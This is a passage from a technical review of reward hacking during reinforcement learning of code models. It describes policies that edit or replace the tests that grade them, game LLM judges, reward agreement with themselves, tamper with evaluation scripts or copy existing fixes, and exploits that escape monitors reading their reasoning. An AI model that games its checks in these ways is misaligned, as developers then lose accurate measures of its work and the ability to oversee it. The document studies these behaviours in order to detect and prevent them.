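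Zhou linked the inflation to the judge with a control experiment. When training rewarded correct answers instead and everything else stayed the same, the gap hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The inflation also varied with the random seed. In five otherwise identical runs with a different model, Gemma-3-12B, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two. A single run without inflation is therefore weak evidence that the next run will avoid it.

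Zhou also tried the judge on code, without training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems and picked one it judged correct. Choosing from 16 programs instead of taking a single one widened the gap between its verdicts and held-out unit tests from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27 to 29 percent.

### When agreement earns the reward

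*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) studies a model, Qwen3-4B-Base, that sets its own training problems. The model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver does badly. A filter called the gate admits a problem to training only if the program runs and prints the same output twice.

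The solver received one of two rewards. The grounded reward went to predictions that matched the program's real output. The self-consistency reward compared 16 predictions for the same problem and gave each one a score equal to the share of the 16 that agreed with it, so a prediction that 12 of them shared scored 0.75 whether or not it was right. Some methods for training on generated tests also reward agreement. Fan and colleagues found that in one of these, ZeroCoder, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong sometimes rose during training.

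The gap is the self-consistency reward minus the solver's accuracy against real outputs. Without the gate, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, which means the 16 predictions nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong. Training could not correct this because every advantage was then zero. With the gate on, and both roles relying only on the model's own answers, the gap stayed near zero.

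Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every expression has exactly one integer value. These are the solver's final accuracies on validation problems:

| Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 14% | 53% |
| Real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Real output | Off | Under 1% | 50–58% |
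| Agreement | Off | Under 1% | 18–38% |

In Python, the solver collapsed without the gate even when it earned reward only for matching the real output. The proposer had filled the training set with programs whose output depended on things like Python's randomized hashing, so there was no stable answer to learn. The gap could not have revealed this, because the reward was already the accuracy on the training problems, and only the validation problems revealed it. In the artificial language, where such programs cannot exist, the grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy, but the agreement reward still did harm. Unstable programs and the agreement reward are therefore separate causes of failure. Generated tests can have the same problem as the Python training set if a test expects one output from a program that could correctly print several.

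Pu and colleagues also report what they call a paradox. Without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed sooner when the proposer's own reward used real outputs than when it used the proposer's guesses. They attribute this to the better-informed proposer writing cleaner problems, on which the 16 predictions can more easily converge on the same wrong answer.

To test how strict the gate has to be, they let through a random share of the problems it would have rejected, using the version where neither role's reward used real outputs. Letting through 5 percent of these problems raised the training gap from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on validation problems of the same kind only fell from 67.4 to 66.8 percent. Accuracy was still 65.1 percent when they let through 20 percent, but fell to 0.4 percent when they let through 40 percent.

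A broader average that mixed these problems with other kinds was less sensitive to the leak. At the 40 percent leak it was 32.9 percent, slightly above its starting value of 31.3 percent, and it fell below that value only at leaks of 70 percent or more. A developer who compared the average only with its starting value would have missed a total collapse on the task the policy was training for. A comparison with a clean run would have exposed the loss, because the average reached 61.9 percent with no leak.

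The sweep shows that a small leak can open a gap without hurting accuracy, so the gap might be useful as an early warning. But the sweep compares finished runs with different leak rates, so it doesn't show whether the gap opens first in a run that later collapses.

In another experiment, the damage took about 250 steps to appear. Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then switched to a 5 percent leak. The run kept pace with a strictly gated one until step 400. By step 450, its accuracy was 42.0 percent, compared with 67.4 percent for the strict run, and at step 500 it was 48.1 percent, compared with 68.6. The size of the loss is harder to interpret, because a 5 percent leak from the start had reduced accuracy by less than a point. Pu and colleagues do not report the spread across repeated runs, so some of the difference may be chance.

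They also argue that their results tighten the condition from Rad and colleagues, under which a policy learns as long as J is positive. Treating the gate as a test of problems gives J = 1 − leak rate, which is still 0.6 at the leak rate where accuracy collapsed. But J originally described which answers earn reward, not which problems enter training. The collapse shows that the rule does not extend to a policy that writes its own problems, but it does not contradict the rule for a fixed set of problems.

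### Repairing real software

Two experiments used GitHub repair tasks, whose tests mostly come from the original developers. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained the coding agent Qwen-Turbo on such tasks. A monitor read the agent's commands and flagged shortcuts, such as searching the internet for the original fix. In a run that did not penalize these shortcuts, the pass rate stayed high late in training, but the share of attempts that passed without a flag dropped sharply. The team does not say at which step this happened.

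Averaged over three benchmarks, that run ended with 40.2 percent of attempts passing cleanly and 28.6 percent passing with a flag, a total of 68.8 percent. A run that penalized flagged behavior ended with 60.5 percent passing cleanly and 0.6 percent passing with a flag, a total of 61.1 percent. Choosing between the two by total pass rate would have favored the run with far more cheating. However, a copied fix can be correct, so the clean pass rate reflects how the agent got its answers as well as whether they were right. The penalized run was also trained against the same kind of monitor that later assessed it, which may make its result look better than it is.

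In their work on SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues found that a model's success rate fell late in training, with no sign of deliberate shortcuts. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 80 steps on 512 tasks and regularly tested it on 100 tasks from other projects. Its average success rate over three runs peaked at 52.5 percent at step 30 and fell to 48.0 percent by step 80. The true decline may be smaller, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually slightly inflated by chance. The comparison with a second training set is more convincing. This set had 512 tasks of matched difficulty, drawn from tasks that Zhang and colleagues had audited, repairing or removing those whose tests rejected correct fixes. Training on it ended at 53.0 percent, and at step 80 each of its three runs scored higher than all three runs on unaudited tasks. If the two sets were equally good, that would happen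 by chance one time in 20.

The audit mainly dealt with false negatives, which lower the training reward and therefore narrow the gap. A developer who watched only for a widening gap could miss this kind of decline, so a score on new problems is worth tracking too.

### The curves together

| Experiment | Policy | Source of reward | Independent measure | When they part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
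| *Countdown-Code*, no fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Checker the policy can edit | Original puzzle | When cheating begins; no step given | Plateau |
| Same | Six other models | Same | Same | Never | No separation |
| *Countdown-Code*, 1.2% cheating examples | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B | Same | Same | Within 100 steps | Divergence |
| *Countdown-Code*, cheating examples removed | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Same | Same | Never | No separation |
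| LeetCode loophole | Qwen3-4B | Tests the policy can replace | Original tests | Steps 80–100 | Mostly cheating; correct answers decline late in some runs |
| Wu and Tang | Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | Same | Original tests | About step 25 | Probably divergence |
| Zhou | Qwen3-4B | Its own verdicts | Known answers | Apart before training | Plateau |
| Zhou | Gemma-3-12B | Its own verdicts | Known answers | During training in 3 of 5 runs | Plateau in 3, no further separation in 2 |
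| Pu and colleagues, gate off | Qwen3-4B-Base | Agreement | Real output | Gap near 1.0 within about 200 steps | Divergence |
| Pu and colleagues, gate on | Qwen3-4B-Base | Agreement | Real output | Never | No separation |
| *The Verification Horizon* | Qwen-Turbo | Repository tests | Passes without a flagged shortcut | Late; no step given | Divergence |
| Zhang and colleagues, unaudited tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | Repository tests | 100 tasks from other projects | Score peaks at step 30 | Score falls; reward curve not given |

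### What sets the timing

Under GRPO, a policy can learn an exploit only after it has written one. If each program uses the exploit with probability h, a group of n programs contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

When Qwen3-4B started the LeetCode runs, the share of its programs that contained an exploit, h, was at most 0.09 percent. Each group had 16 programs, so at most about 1.4 percent of groups contained an exploit. With 256 programs per step, that is at most about one such group every four or five steps. Once h reaches 5 percent, 56 percent of groups contain one. The reward can therefore look normal for a long time before the exploit spreads quickly.

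How often each model replaced the tests at the start of training probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of LeetCode runs. Qwen3-4B almost never did so at first, and took 80 to 100 steps to learn that it earned reward. Phi-4-mini and Llama often wrote their own tests from the first step and needed only about 25. The experiments also used different models and reward sizes, so the starting rate may not fully explain the difference. *Countdown-Code* found a similar pattern, in which a higher proportion of cheating examples generally made cheating start earlier.

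How often a model tries an exploit matters only if the exploit works. Wu and Tang's models often wrote tests in the first ten steps but got little reward for it, so they stopped. The Qwen Team's agent tampered with the evaluation scripts in 8.3 percent of attempts, but 41 percent of those attempts passed, compared with 60 percent of all attempts. It retrieved existing solutions in 4.3 percent of attempts, and 72 percent of those passed, so training would tend to reinforce this rarer shortcut.

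An exploit spreads fastest on problems that the policy cannot solve, because a passing program's advantage shrinks as more of its group passes. In a group of 16, a lone exploit has an advantage of +3.87 if every other program fails. If eight of the others are correct, its advantage is only +0.88, and the same update also reinforces the eight correct programs.

Wu and Tang tested this in two ways. When they replaced the hard problems with easy ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to cheating, while Llama solved fewer of them and did return to cheating. They then limited the number of correct programs per step that could influence the update, with limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models turned to cheating. This is good evidence that training reward and held-out correctness separate sooner when honest solutions earn little reward, at least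 when a complete exploit is easy to find.

Thin coverage in generated tests should produce a different curve, because some of the policy's ordinary buggy code already passes, without the policy having to discover the weakness. As in Zhou's experiment, training reward and held-out correctness will differ before training starts, so the important question is whether the difference grows during training. It will probably grow gradually rather than suddenly, unless the policy can see or edit the tests.

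### The curve nobody has plotted

In most of these separations, the policy could edit the checker, persuade a judge, or earn reward for agreeing with itself. All three let a policy use one trick on nearly every problem. With a fixed suite of generated tests that the policy cannot edit, reward and held-out correctness would probably separate more slowly and by less than these curves show.

Runs with ordinary test suites show a milder separation. Zhang found a roughly constant share of false positives over 400 steps. In the audited SWE-Gym runs, on tasks that had extra tests, about 19 percent of the patches that passed the reward tests failed the extra ones throughout the 80 steps. But people wrote the reward tests in both experiments, so neither shows what happens when a model writes tests with wrong expected outputs. None of these experiments plots the reward from a fixed suite of generated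 tests beside the same programs' pass rate on human-written tests. ZeroCoder's record of wrongly rewarded programs comes closest, but its selectors decided the reward by agreement and its tests changed during the run.

Papers on test generation often plot only the reward. In *ATGEN*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write tests that expose bugs, then used its tests to train a 3-billion-parameter code model. In their plots, the code model's reward rises higher with ATGEN's tests than with tests from an untrained model, which they present as evidence of a better learning signal. The reward averages three parts, two of which concern formatting and quickly reach 1.0. With the untrained model's tests, it levels off at about 0.7, which means that only about 10 percent of the tests were passing.

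The difference between the curves could come from better programs, easier tests, or tests with the same mistakes as the programs. The last is a real possibility, because ATGEN's own evaluation found wrong expected outputs in about a quarter of its tests. The code model trained with ATGEN's tests scored higher on two benchmarks at the end, which supports the claim that those tests are better for training. But final scores don't show whether or when reward and correctness separated during training. Li and colleagues had human-written tests for the problems used to train the test writer. Running similar tests on the code model's programs every few steps would have produced a correctness curve to compare with the reward curve.

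## Stopping a run when the two measures diverge

Training software usually saves the model at regular intervals, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. A developer who stops a run chooses a checkpoint to keep and gives up any improvement that more training might have brought. The developer could keep the checkpoint with the highest held-out pass rate, stop when the gap between the two measures passes a threshold, or stop when the false-positive rate rises, and these rules can lead to different checkpoints for the same run.

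### One run, three answers

In this invented run, the reward tests always reject 5 percent of correct programs. The held-out suite is perfect, so its pass rate equals the model's accuracy.

| Step | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Training reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 300 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
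| 400 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.24 |

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest held-out accuracy selects step 300. A threshold of 0.20 on the gap between the two measures stops the run at step 400, after held-out accuracy has dropped 6 points. Stopping when the false-positive rate is more than 5 points above its starting value ends the run at step 200, when held-out accuracy is still 2 points below its peak.

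The gap is a poor signal for stopping a run here because it shrinks when accuracy rises. Rising accuracy is the only reason it shrinks in the first 100 steps. In the next 100 steps, it shrinks again even though the generated tests accept a larger share of wrong programs. If accuracy had stayed at 0.60, the gap would have grown to 0.12. A gap threshold can also end a good run if the human-written suite rejects many correct programs.

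With a good human-written suite, the false-positive rate avoids these problems, but it can also rise just because the policy improves more on problems with sound tests. Suppose half the coding problems have sound tests that accept 10 percent of wrong programs, and the other half have leaky tests that accept 50 percent. With an accuracy of 0.4 on both halves, the overall rate is 0.30. If accuracy then rises to 0.9 on the sound half and 0.5 on the leaky half, most of the remaining wrong programs come from the leaky half, and the overall rate rises to 0.43. The policy has improved on both halves, and each half's tests still accept the same share of wrong programs. A developer can avoid this false alarm by calculating the rate separately for each half and averaging the two with fixed weights.

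The false-positive rate also gets noisier as the policy improves, because there are fewer wrong programs to count. With one program for each of 400 problems, the standard error is about 3 points at step 0 of the invented run and 4.4 points at step 200, so the rise from 0.30 to 0.38 is only about one and a half times its standard error. Even a real rise may do no harm, since the ZeroCoder models improved despite rising selection noise.

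The held-out pass rate is closest to what the developer cares about, but the developer can identify its peak only by training past it, and a plateau has no clear peak. The pass rate also doesn't measure how the policy earns its reward. At step 300, more than half of the wrong programs pass the reward tests, so this checkpoint may be the best one to release but a bad starting point for further training. It therefore makes sense to choose the checkpoint by held-out pass rate and to treat a rising false-positive rate as a reason to read some of the programs.

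### How many problems a decision takes

Suppose the developer runs one program for each of 200 problems at two checkpoints. Let b be the share of problems that go from pass to fail and c the share that go from fail to pass. The pass rate changes by c − b, and the standard error of that change is

√[(b + c − (c − b)²) / n]

where n is the number of problems. If 10 percent of the problems change outcome and the net change is small, this is about √(0.10/200), or 2.2 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give 4.9 points for pass rates near 0.4, because that calculation ignores how many problems had the same outcome both times.

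With 200 problems, a 2-point drop is less than one standard error. It takes about 1,000 problems for that drop to equal two standard errors. Even then, the developer would detect a true 2-point drop only about half the time, because chance makes the measured drop smaller than the true one as often as larger. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 2,000 problems.

In Zhang and colleagues' SWE-Gym runs, the average score on 100 tasks fell by 4.5 points after its peak. If 10 percent of the tasks changed outcome, the standard error for a single run would be 3.2 points, so a developer with only one run would have had little reason to stop it.

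The assumption that only 10 percent of problems change outcome may also be optimistic. If a policy solves a problem half the time, two attempts will have different outcomes half the time, even if training has changed nothing. Sampling eight programs per problem instead of one would cut the standard error on 200 problems from 2.2 to 0.8 points if luck caused all the changes, but would not help if they all reflected lasting changes in what the policy can solve. Extra programs are still worth trying before extra problems, because they need only computing time, while extra problems need more human-written tests.

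### Forty checks

If a developer checks the run 40 times, and each check independently has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent.

Real checks are not independent. Neighboring checkpoints are nearly the same model, they are tested on the same problems, and the developer often compares them with the same earlier score. If one check gives a false alarm, the next one probably will too, so the false alarms cluster in fewer runs. If all 40 checks always agreed, the chance of a false alarm during a run would be 5 percent. The true chance is between 5 and 87 percent, depending on how quickly the model changes.

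If each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, eight independent checks have a 34 percent chance of producing at least one. Checking less often lowers that chance. Requiring a drop of about three standard errors before stopping the run keeps it below 5 percent however the checks are correlated, but a 2-point drop reaches that threshold only with about 2,300 problems.

An alarm can be more sensitive if it only pauses the run. The developer can test the suspicious checkpoint on a second group of problems and resume training if the drop does not appear there.

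Noise can also make a flat run seem to have peaked and declined. If the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 2.2 points, each checkpoint contributes about 1.6 points of noise. Among 40 equally good checkpoints with independent noise of that size, the highest score would be about 3.4 points above the average.

### Using the same suite again

Part of the best checkpoint's lead is luck on the particular problems in the suite and will disappear on other problems. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists checking a stopping condition among the ways that analysts overfit to held-out data.

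This problem is manageable in a single run where the developer uses the suite only to decide when to stop, because the checkpoints do not depend on the suite and the developer is choosing from a fixed list. For k checkpoints and n problems, the probability that any measured pass rate is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 400 problems, the 95 percent bound on the error is 6.8 percentage points for one checkpoint and 9.6 points for all 40 at once.

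The risk is greater when the developer uses the results to choose the learning rate or the test filter for the next run. The new checkpoints then depend on the suite, and the bound no longer applies.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can examine the training set freely but can query the holdout set only through Thresholdout. For each query, such as a model's accuracy, the algorithm calculates the average on both sets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training-set average, so the analyst learns only that the two averages are close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. It stops responding to queries when the budget reaches zero.

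A developer who adapts Thresholdout for code would do better to compare two groups of problems that both have human-written tests, and use Thresholdout to protect one of them. The training reward should not be used as the training-set average. Generated and human-written tests differ in quality, so the two averages would often disagree for reasons unrelated to overfitting, and these disagreements would quickly exhaust the budget.

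Most developers have too few problems to get the formal guarantee. For 40 questions, answers accurate to 5 points, 95 percent confidence and a budget of five, Dwork and colleagues' formulas require at least 3 million problems. That is a worst-case figure, but a developer with a few hundred problems can apply only the general idea of revealing as little about the suite as possible.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose a simpler method for machine-learning competitions, in which entrants submit predictions many times and see their scores on a public leaderboard. They first show that an entrant can cheat by submitting many random guesses at a list of yes-or-no labels, keeping those that get more than half right, and combining them by majority vote. The combined guess scores well on the labels used for the leaderboard but no better than chance on the rest. A developer who tries many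 arbitrary settings and keeps those that score well could do the same thing by accident.

The Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. One version sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference, which would be 2.2 points in the example with 200 problems. If a leaderboard reports every score, an entrant can make the error grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of examples. With the Ladder, the worst-case error grows only as the cube root of log(k)/n. Because the Ladder never reports a decline, a developer using it would have to stop the run after a set number of checks without a new best.

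Reusing a suite does not always do much damage. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition with the Ladder and got almost the same rankings, because the entrants had barely overfitted. They suggest that people who only check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are already using something like the Ladder. A suite shared between runs needs to be larger, though. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. By that estimate, ten runs that each track their own best score on a shared suite would need about ten times as many problems.

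These methods limit overfitting but do not eliminate it, so the developer also needs a final test suite that hasn't influenced any decision. Kaggle ranks final entries on a private set for this reason. In the three-way split described earlier, the developer can use the tuning problems to decide when to stop, then test the chosen checkpoint once on the untouched problems. If the developer changes the run because of a disappointing result, those problems become tuning problems, and the developer needs new ones for the next final score.

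### A rule with a proof

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that guarantees the true reward never falls during a run. The developer doesn't need to measure the true reward during the run, but must know roughly how far the proxy reward can be from it.

A policy's occupancy measure lists how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the proxy and the true reward are two directions in the space of these frequencies. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, a policy that moves straight in the proxy's direction also gains true reward. But the frequencies have limits. For example, a policy that already takes an action every time it can cannot take it more often. When the policy reaches such a limit, it has to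 change direction, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

The stopping rule follows from the geometry. Suppose the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, and the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. In the worst case, the angle between the movement and the true reward is φ + θ, and the true reward falls once this exceeds 90 degrees. This happens when cos φ is less than sin θ. The proxy reward gained per unit of movement is proportional to cos φ, so the developer should stop when

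gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × largest possible gain per unit of distance

The run stops when the gain per unit of distance falls below half its maximum if θ is 30 degrees, or below 87 percent of its maximum if θ is 60 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated problems with up to 512 situations. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments without the rule and in none with it, but with the rule the policy lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within θ of the proxy could fall, even though most such rewards would still be rising.

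The guarantee fails if the real angle is larger than θ. The rule also requires the occupancy measure. A developer can calculate this for a small grid but can only estimate it for a language model, because each unfinished program is a separate situation.

The angle is a problem for code too, because it gives equal weight to every possible program, however unlikely the policy is to write it. For example, if we treat writing a program as a single choice, and if only a tiny share of possible programs pass the tests and nine in ten of those are wrong, then cos θ is √0.1 and θ is about 72 degrees. The rule would then stop training once the gain per unit of distance fell below 95 percent of its maximum, which would probably be very early.

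Moya and colleagues proved that a training log alone is not enough to identify false positives, and that limit still applies to this rule. Setting θ requires evidence from outside the log, and Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from a trusted measure such as expert judgment.

### Early stopping in self-training

The clearest example of successful early stopping comes from mathematics. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pseudo-labels, treating the most common of its 32 answers to each problem as correct.

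On DAPO, a set of about 17,400 mathematics problems, the model at first improved about as quickly as one rewarded for correct answers. Its score on other test sets peaked around 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By step 1,200, it answered 1 to every problem. Its reward and its KL divergence from the starting model both jumped at about the time of the collapse, so the training log did contain a warning in this case.

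Shafayat and colleagues held out 1 percent of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the correct answers to those problems to choose when to stop. The chosen checkpoint was close to the best one on every other test set, because all the scores peaked at nearly the same step.

A small suite was enough because the collapse was large. Other experiments with majority voting have produced similar failures. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines after an early peak for three Qwen models, especially on harder questions. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model worked out the correct answers to two science questions in its reasoning, then gave 0 as the final answer to both and received full reward. A developer could detect such a collapse with a few dozen problems. With a fixed suite of generated tests, declines of only a few points seem more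 likely, and a suite of 174 problems could easily miss them.

Stopping at the peak also left the model well short of what training with a better reward could achieve. On DAPO, its best checkpoint reached about 75 percent of the final performance of the model trained on correct answers, and that model was still improving.

Shafayat and colleagues found two ways to avoid the collapse without stopping early. The first was to use the original model's majority answers as fixed labels, which worked about as well as updating the labels and was much more stable. Like a fixed suite of generated tests, these labels do not change with the policy. The second was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. This prevented a collapse during three passes through the data, possibly because nearly all the answers already agreed, so there was little reward left to gain.

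### Warnings from a detector

A developer can also stop a run when a detector finds unusual behavior. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) designed a detector for chatbots trained with a reward model. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each reply into a short list of numbers and is trained to keep only what helps predict human preferences. They record these numbers for the chatbot's replies before reinforcement learning. During training, they flag a new reply if its numbers are so far from those of the original replies that fewer than 1 percent of the originals should be as far away. They call the share of flagged replies the Mahalanobis outlier probability and propose using it to decide when to stop.

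Across four language models and 15 datasets, the replies that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently outliers in InfoRM's latent space. The pattern did not appear in an ordinary reward model, so a developer would need to train one like InfoRM to use this check.

For code, this kind of detector would probably be better at catching a new exploit than ordinary bugs. A policy that starts replacing its tests would produce unusual programs. But the wrong programs that passed the MBPP tests in Zhang's experiment contained mistakes the models had been making before training, so they would look normal. A policy that learns a better algorithm could also produce outliers, so an alarm is a good reason to check the held-out suite, but not enough to stop training.

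EleutherAI, a research group, tried to detect exploits before they became common. The researchers gave a model the opening words of reasoning that leads to an exploit, measured how often it went on to cheat, and adjusted for how unlikely the model was to write those words on its own. Early in training, the resulting estimate was too low by a factor of about 100 to 100,000. The trend in the estimate over the first few checkpoints was more useful, and perfectly separated the 6 cases in which an exploit became common from the 10 in which it did not. This was an easy test, though, because it mostly compared a model trained on examples of exploits with models that were not. The researchers also used ordinary fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

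Early exploits often seemed accidental. At one early checkpoint, 35 of the 56 successful exploits (62.5 percent) came after reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". A monitor that searches the model's reasoning for signs of intent could therefore miss an exploit just as training begins to reinforce it.

### Predicting the onset before the run

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before a run begins, when reward hacking will take over. They define its onset as the first step at which at least half of the policy's programs are hacks. Their experiments use LeetCode problems with either the replaceable test function described earlier or a second loophole, in which the policy can earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the prompt.

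SimHack represents the model only by the probabilities, for each problem, that its next program will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws a group of outcomes, calculates advantages as in GRPO, and updates the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the current batch. It uses a few real runs to estimate the size of these updates. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onset steps.

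Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training setups. Its predictions of the median onset were off by an average of 11.3 percent, and the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the setups was 0.85. Using five real runs of each setup to predict five others gave an error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67, so SimHack was more accurate and took less compute.

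They then used it to compare different orders for the training problems. The four orders they selected delayed the onset by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four standard ones. Starting with easy problems tended to make the onset earlier, perhaps because it leaves the hard problems until the end, when hacks face little competition from correct programs. This is compatible with the benefit Shafayat and colleagues found from easy problems, since they left the hard ones out. Writing more programs per problem also tended to make the onset earlier. Models that hacked more often at the start did not always reach the onset sooner, so the starting rate is a less reliable guide than the earlier LeetCode comparison suggested.

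A developer could use such a prediction to schedule held-out checks, running few at first and more as the predicted onset approaches. Stopping the run at the onset is too late, because by then half of the programs are hacks.

SimHack needs earlier runs on the same set of problems and a way to recognize the hacks, so it cannot predict an exploit that nobody has seen. The trusted tests in these experiments also supplied part of the reward, so they were not a held-out suite. The results also do not show that SimHack could predict a gradual rise in ordinary false positives.

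### Stop, roll back or repair

Stopping the run takes the least effort, but it leaves the faulty tests in place for the next run. The developer could instead return to an earlier checkpoint and continue training, with or without repairing the tests. No published experiment appears to compare these options for code models, but the way GRPO works suggests when each makes sense.

Rolling back without repairing anything leaves the policy's incentives unchanged. Another run may still turn out better by chance. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which only 5 of 10 runs with different random seeds collapsed. But a developer who keeps trying until a run looks good is again selecting on the held-out suite and needs unused problems to check the chosen run.

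If the developer repairs the tests, programs that use the exploit no longer earn reward, and training can make them rarer. But this works only if some other programs in the group pass. Suppose 95 percent of the policy's programs use the exploit and 40 percent of the rest are correct. Then only 2 percent of programs are correct, and about 15 percent of groups of eight contain a correct one. In the other 85 percent of groups, every program fails the repaired tests, so the policy learns nothing from them. If only half the programs use the exploit, 83 percent of groups contain a correct program. Recovery is therefore much easier if the developer repairs the tests before most programs use the exploit.

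The best checkpoint for resuming may be earlier than the best one for release. In the invented run, step 300 has the highest accuracy, but its false-positive rate has already risen from 0.30 to 0.55. If the repair might be incomplete, step 100 is safer, although training then has to regain 12 points of accuracy. Going back further also helps because held-out scores may not fall until some time after the first harmful updates.

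| What the developer sees | Likely cause | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| The gap shrinks and the false-positive rate is steady | Accuracy has risen | Continue |
| The false-positive rate rises on a few problems | Holes in those problems' tests | Repair or remove those tests and continue |
| The false-positive rate rises on most problems | An exploit that works on many problems | Pause, repair the tests and resume from before it spread |
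| The held-out pass rate falls and the false-positive rate is steady | Reward tests that reject correct programs, or too many passes over the same problems | Keep the best checkpoint and read the rejected programs |

After repairing the generated tests, the developer should rescore the chosen checkpoint with them before resuming training, so that a lower reward from stricter tests is not mistaken for a decline in the policy. If the developer used results on held-out problems to find the faulty tests, those held-out problems now belong in the tuning group.

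Repairing the tests may also be too slow. Deng and colleagues call repair a bottleneck because loopholes can appear faster than developers can fix them. In that case, the developer can remove the affected problems and train on the rest, or keep the best checkpoint and repair the tests before the next run.
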